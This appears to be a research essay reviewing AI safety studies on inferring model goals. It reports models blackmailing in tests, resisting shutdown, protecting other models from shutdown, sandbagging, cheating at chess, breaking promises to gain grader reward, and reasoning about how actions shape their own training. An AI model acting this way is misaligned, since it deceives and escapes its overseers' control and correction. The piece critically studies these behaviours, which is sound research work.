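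The difference was also large in a separate set of automated audits, which covered more distant situations. The model trained on advice misbehaved less overall than those trained on near copies. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on near copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A low score on the test was therefore weak evidence that a model had a general goal of behaving ethically, much as a mantid's preference for deep pools over puddles was weak evidence of how it would behave on a road.

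Kutasov and colleagues compared many sets of training text on the same tests, so the best set's score is probably somewhat inflated. This is less of a concern for the audits. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so training on advice alone is not enough.

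They also asked why the models had blackmailed people. Anthropic's training might have encouraged it by accident, or might have carried over badly from other tasks. They favour a third explanation, that the safety training had too few examples of models acting on their own, so in the test the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. On this account, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

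This explanation predicts that details of the story will affect the model's behaviour. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Attributing the misbehaviour to a desire to survive would give no reason to expect this. The explanation also predicts that training on different stories will reduce misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The prediction held, but we can't tell from the result whether the stories changed a goal or only the role the model thought it was playing.

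### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Some models have appeared to resist shutdown in tests, which could suggest a goal of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a 2025 analysis of one such test. The models were told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but it was unclear which took priority. The resistance vanished when the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, and also when the shutdown came only after the task, so that the two no longer conflicted.

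A strong goal of self-preservation should have survived both changes, so the prediction failed. The researchers don't rule out a weaker preference for survival, and accept that resistance could return under different conditions. One commenter on the analysis objects that a model may still recognize that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, the results are evidence only against models valuing survival as an end in itself, and they could still value it as a means to an assigned goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports later experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, although those researchers had not stressed the importance of completing a task.

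### The lesson of the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that much research on AI "scheming" is open to this kind of doubt. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

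A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Reports like this caused great excitement. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed it statistically. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs but only repeated a request for an orange.

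Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models as having beliefs and intentions that the results don't support. They say that these faults do not affect every study, and that they want better research because they take the risks seriously.

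In a study of "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They took this as a warning that tests of a model's abilities might be unreliable, but the model may have just been following instructions. In another study, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it may just have been playing badly.

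Summerfield and colleagues also suggest a control for shutdown tests. Suppose that a model has instructions to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and it wavers between them. If it wavers just as much between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering over shutdown is not evidence of a desire to survive, because the model also wavers when its survival is not at stake. Like the nylon implant in the research on infected wasps, this control would check whether the behaviour appears without its supposed cause.

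Researchers whose studies were criticized have accepted much of this, but not all. They agree that controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in practice, but they argue that one clear exception is enough to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules. They also defend using terms like "belief" and "desire". Deception, for example, is hard to define without such terms, because it means trying to make someone believe something you don't believe yourself.

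The sharpest disagreement is about role-play. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster is little evidence of what the actor wants. The reply is that users mostly meet a single character, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants. This seems right, but a goal that predicts well for one character may not predict well for another played by the same model. When Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name, its behaviour changed too.

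### Errors that serve no goal

If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the failures of language models are. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times, and divided its average error into two parts:

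error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, suppose a model's programs fail a test in 40% of attempts. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, bias² is 0.4², or 0.16, and variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The error-incoherence is then 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24), or 60%.

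On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained the result by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same science questions and programming tasks. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

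In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest. The measure might account for some of this. If a better model failed the test in the example only 10% of the time, its error-incoherence would be 90%, simply because it failed less often. This effect can't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, because they were similarly accurate.

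Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But consistency is an imperfect sign of a goal. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time without having an unusual goal, and a model with a wrong goal may pursue it erratically. The study also used models from 2025, which are well behind the best current ones.

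The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Most had a clear right answer, and the researchers think that training had not rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They expect consistent errors to dominate where it had. The late version of o3 may be an example, since it broke its promise in 87% of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Someone who knew the goal and the belief could have predicted most of the failures on that task, but knowing a model's goal may not help much to predict which mistake it will make on a long and difficult science question.

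### Is written reasoning evidence of a goal?

Unlike parasites, many language models write out reasoning before they act, and some of it is about goals. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally wrote about how its actions would affect future models, without being asked and in tests that did not mention training. For instance, it sometimes reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

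GLM-5.3 seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. A model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to protect them from training. Højmark and Newman think this reasoning most likely developed from elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

A model's written reasoning does not settle what the model wants, because it can leave out what influenced the model. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slipped hints into questions. The models often changed their answers to match the hints, but mentioned them in only 20–30% of those cases. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite a test that monitored a Claude model's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning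 mentioned one.

Written reasoning can also include so many motives that it is hard to tell which ones mattered. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, aims to distinguish scheming models from confused ones, since the two need different remedies. In one test, the model Kimi K2.5 often reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, and its reasoning included many motives at once. A later version of the paper reports that, when the researchers changed parts of the situation, removing the ethical content had the largest effect on the behaviour, although ethics was not the motive that appeared most often in the model's reasoning.

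The text can also be inconsistent. In a post on models that reason about how people test and train them, OpenAI notes that a model may switch between stated beliefs about its situation, or use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. This makes it hard to know which belief to use in a prediction.

The experiments on o3 suggest that how often a model mentions a goal is a poor measure of how much the goal affects its behaviour. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions both wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts. Yet in the promise task, changing what they believed about the grader had a far larger effect on the late version than on the early one. This is not a direct comparison, because the tasks were different.

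Reading a model's written reasoning before it acts can still help predict what it will do. In one attempt at the promise task, the late version of o3 wrote that it would make the promise and then use the tool anyway, and it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations of models' behaviour by whether they helped predict what would happen when someone edited the instructions. AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted this no better than agents that only read the transcript, though that doesn't show that transcripts are reliable.

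A model's written reasoning is best treated as more behaviour to explain and as a source of hypotheses. It may suggest a goal immediately, but researchers still have to derive a prediction from that goal and test it.

For GLM-5.3, researchers could adapt the method that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used on o3. One copy of the model would learn that its developers use a certain kind of transcript for further training, and another that they score such transcripts but then discard them. Both copies would expect a grader, so a model whose only goal was a high score should behave the same in both cases. A model with the goal of shaping its successors should act more carefully when it believed its actions would affect training. If the model's reasoning about training is just a habit of writing, the two copies might write different things about training but should act alike.
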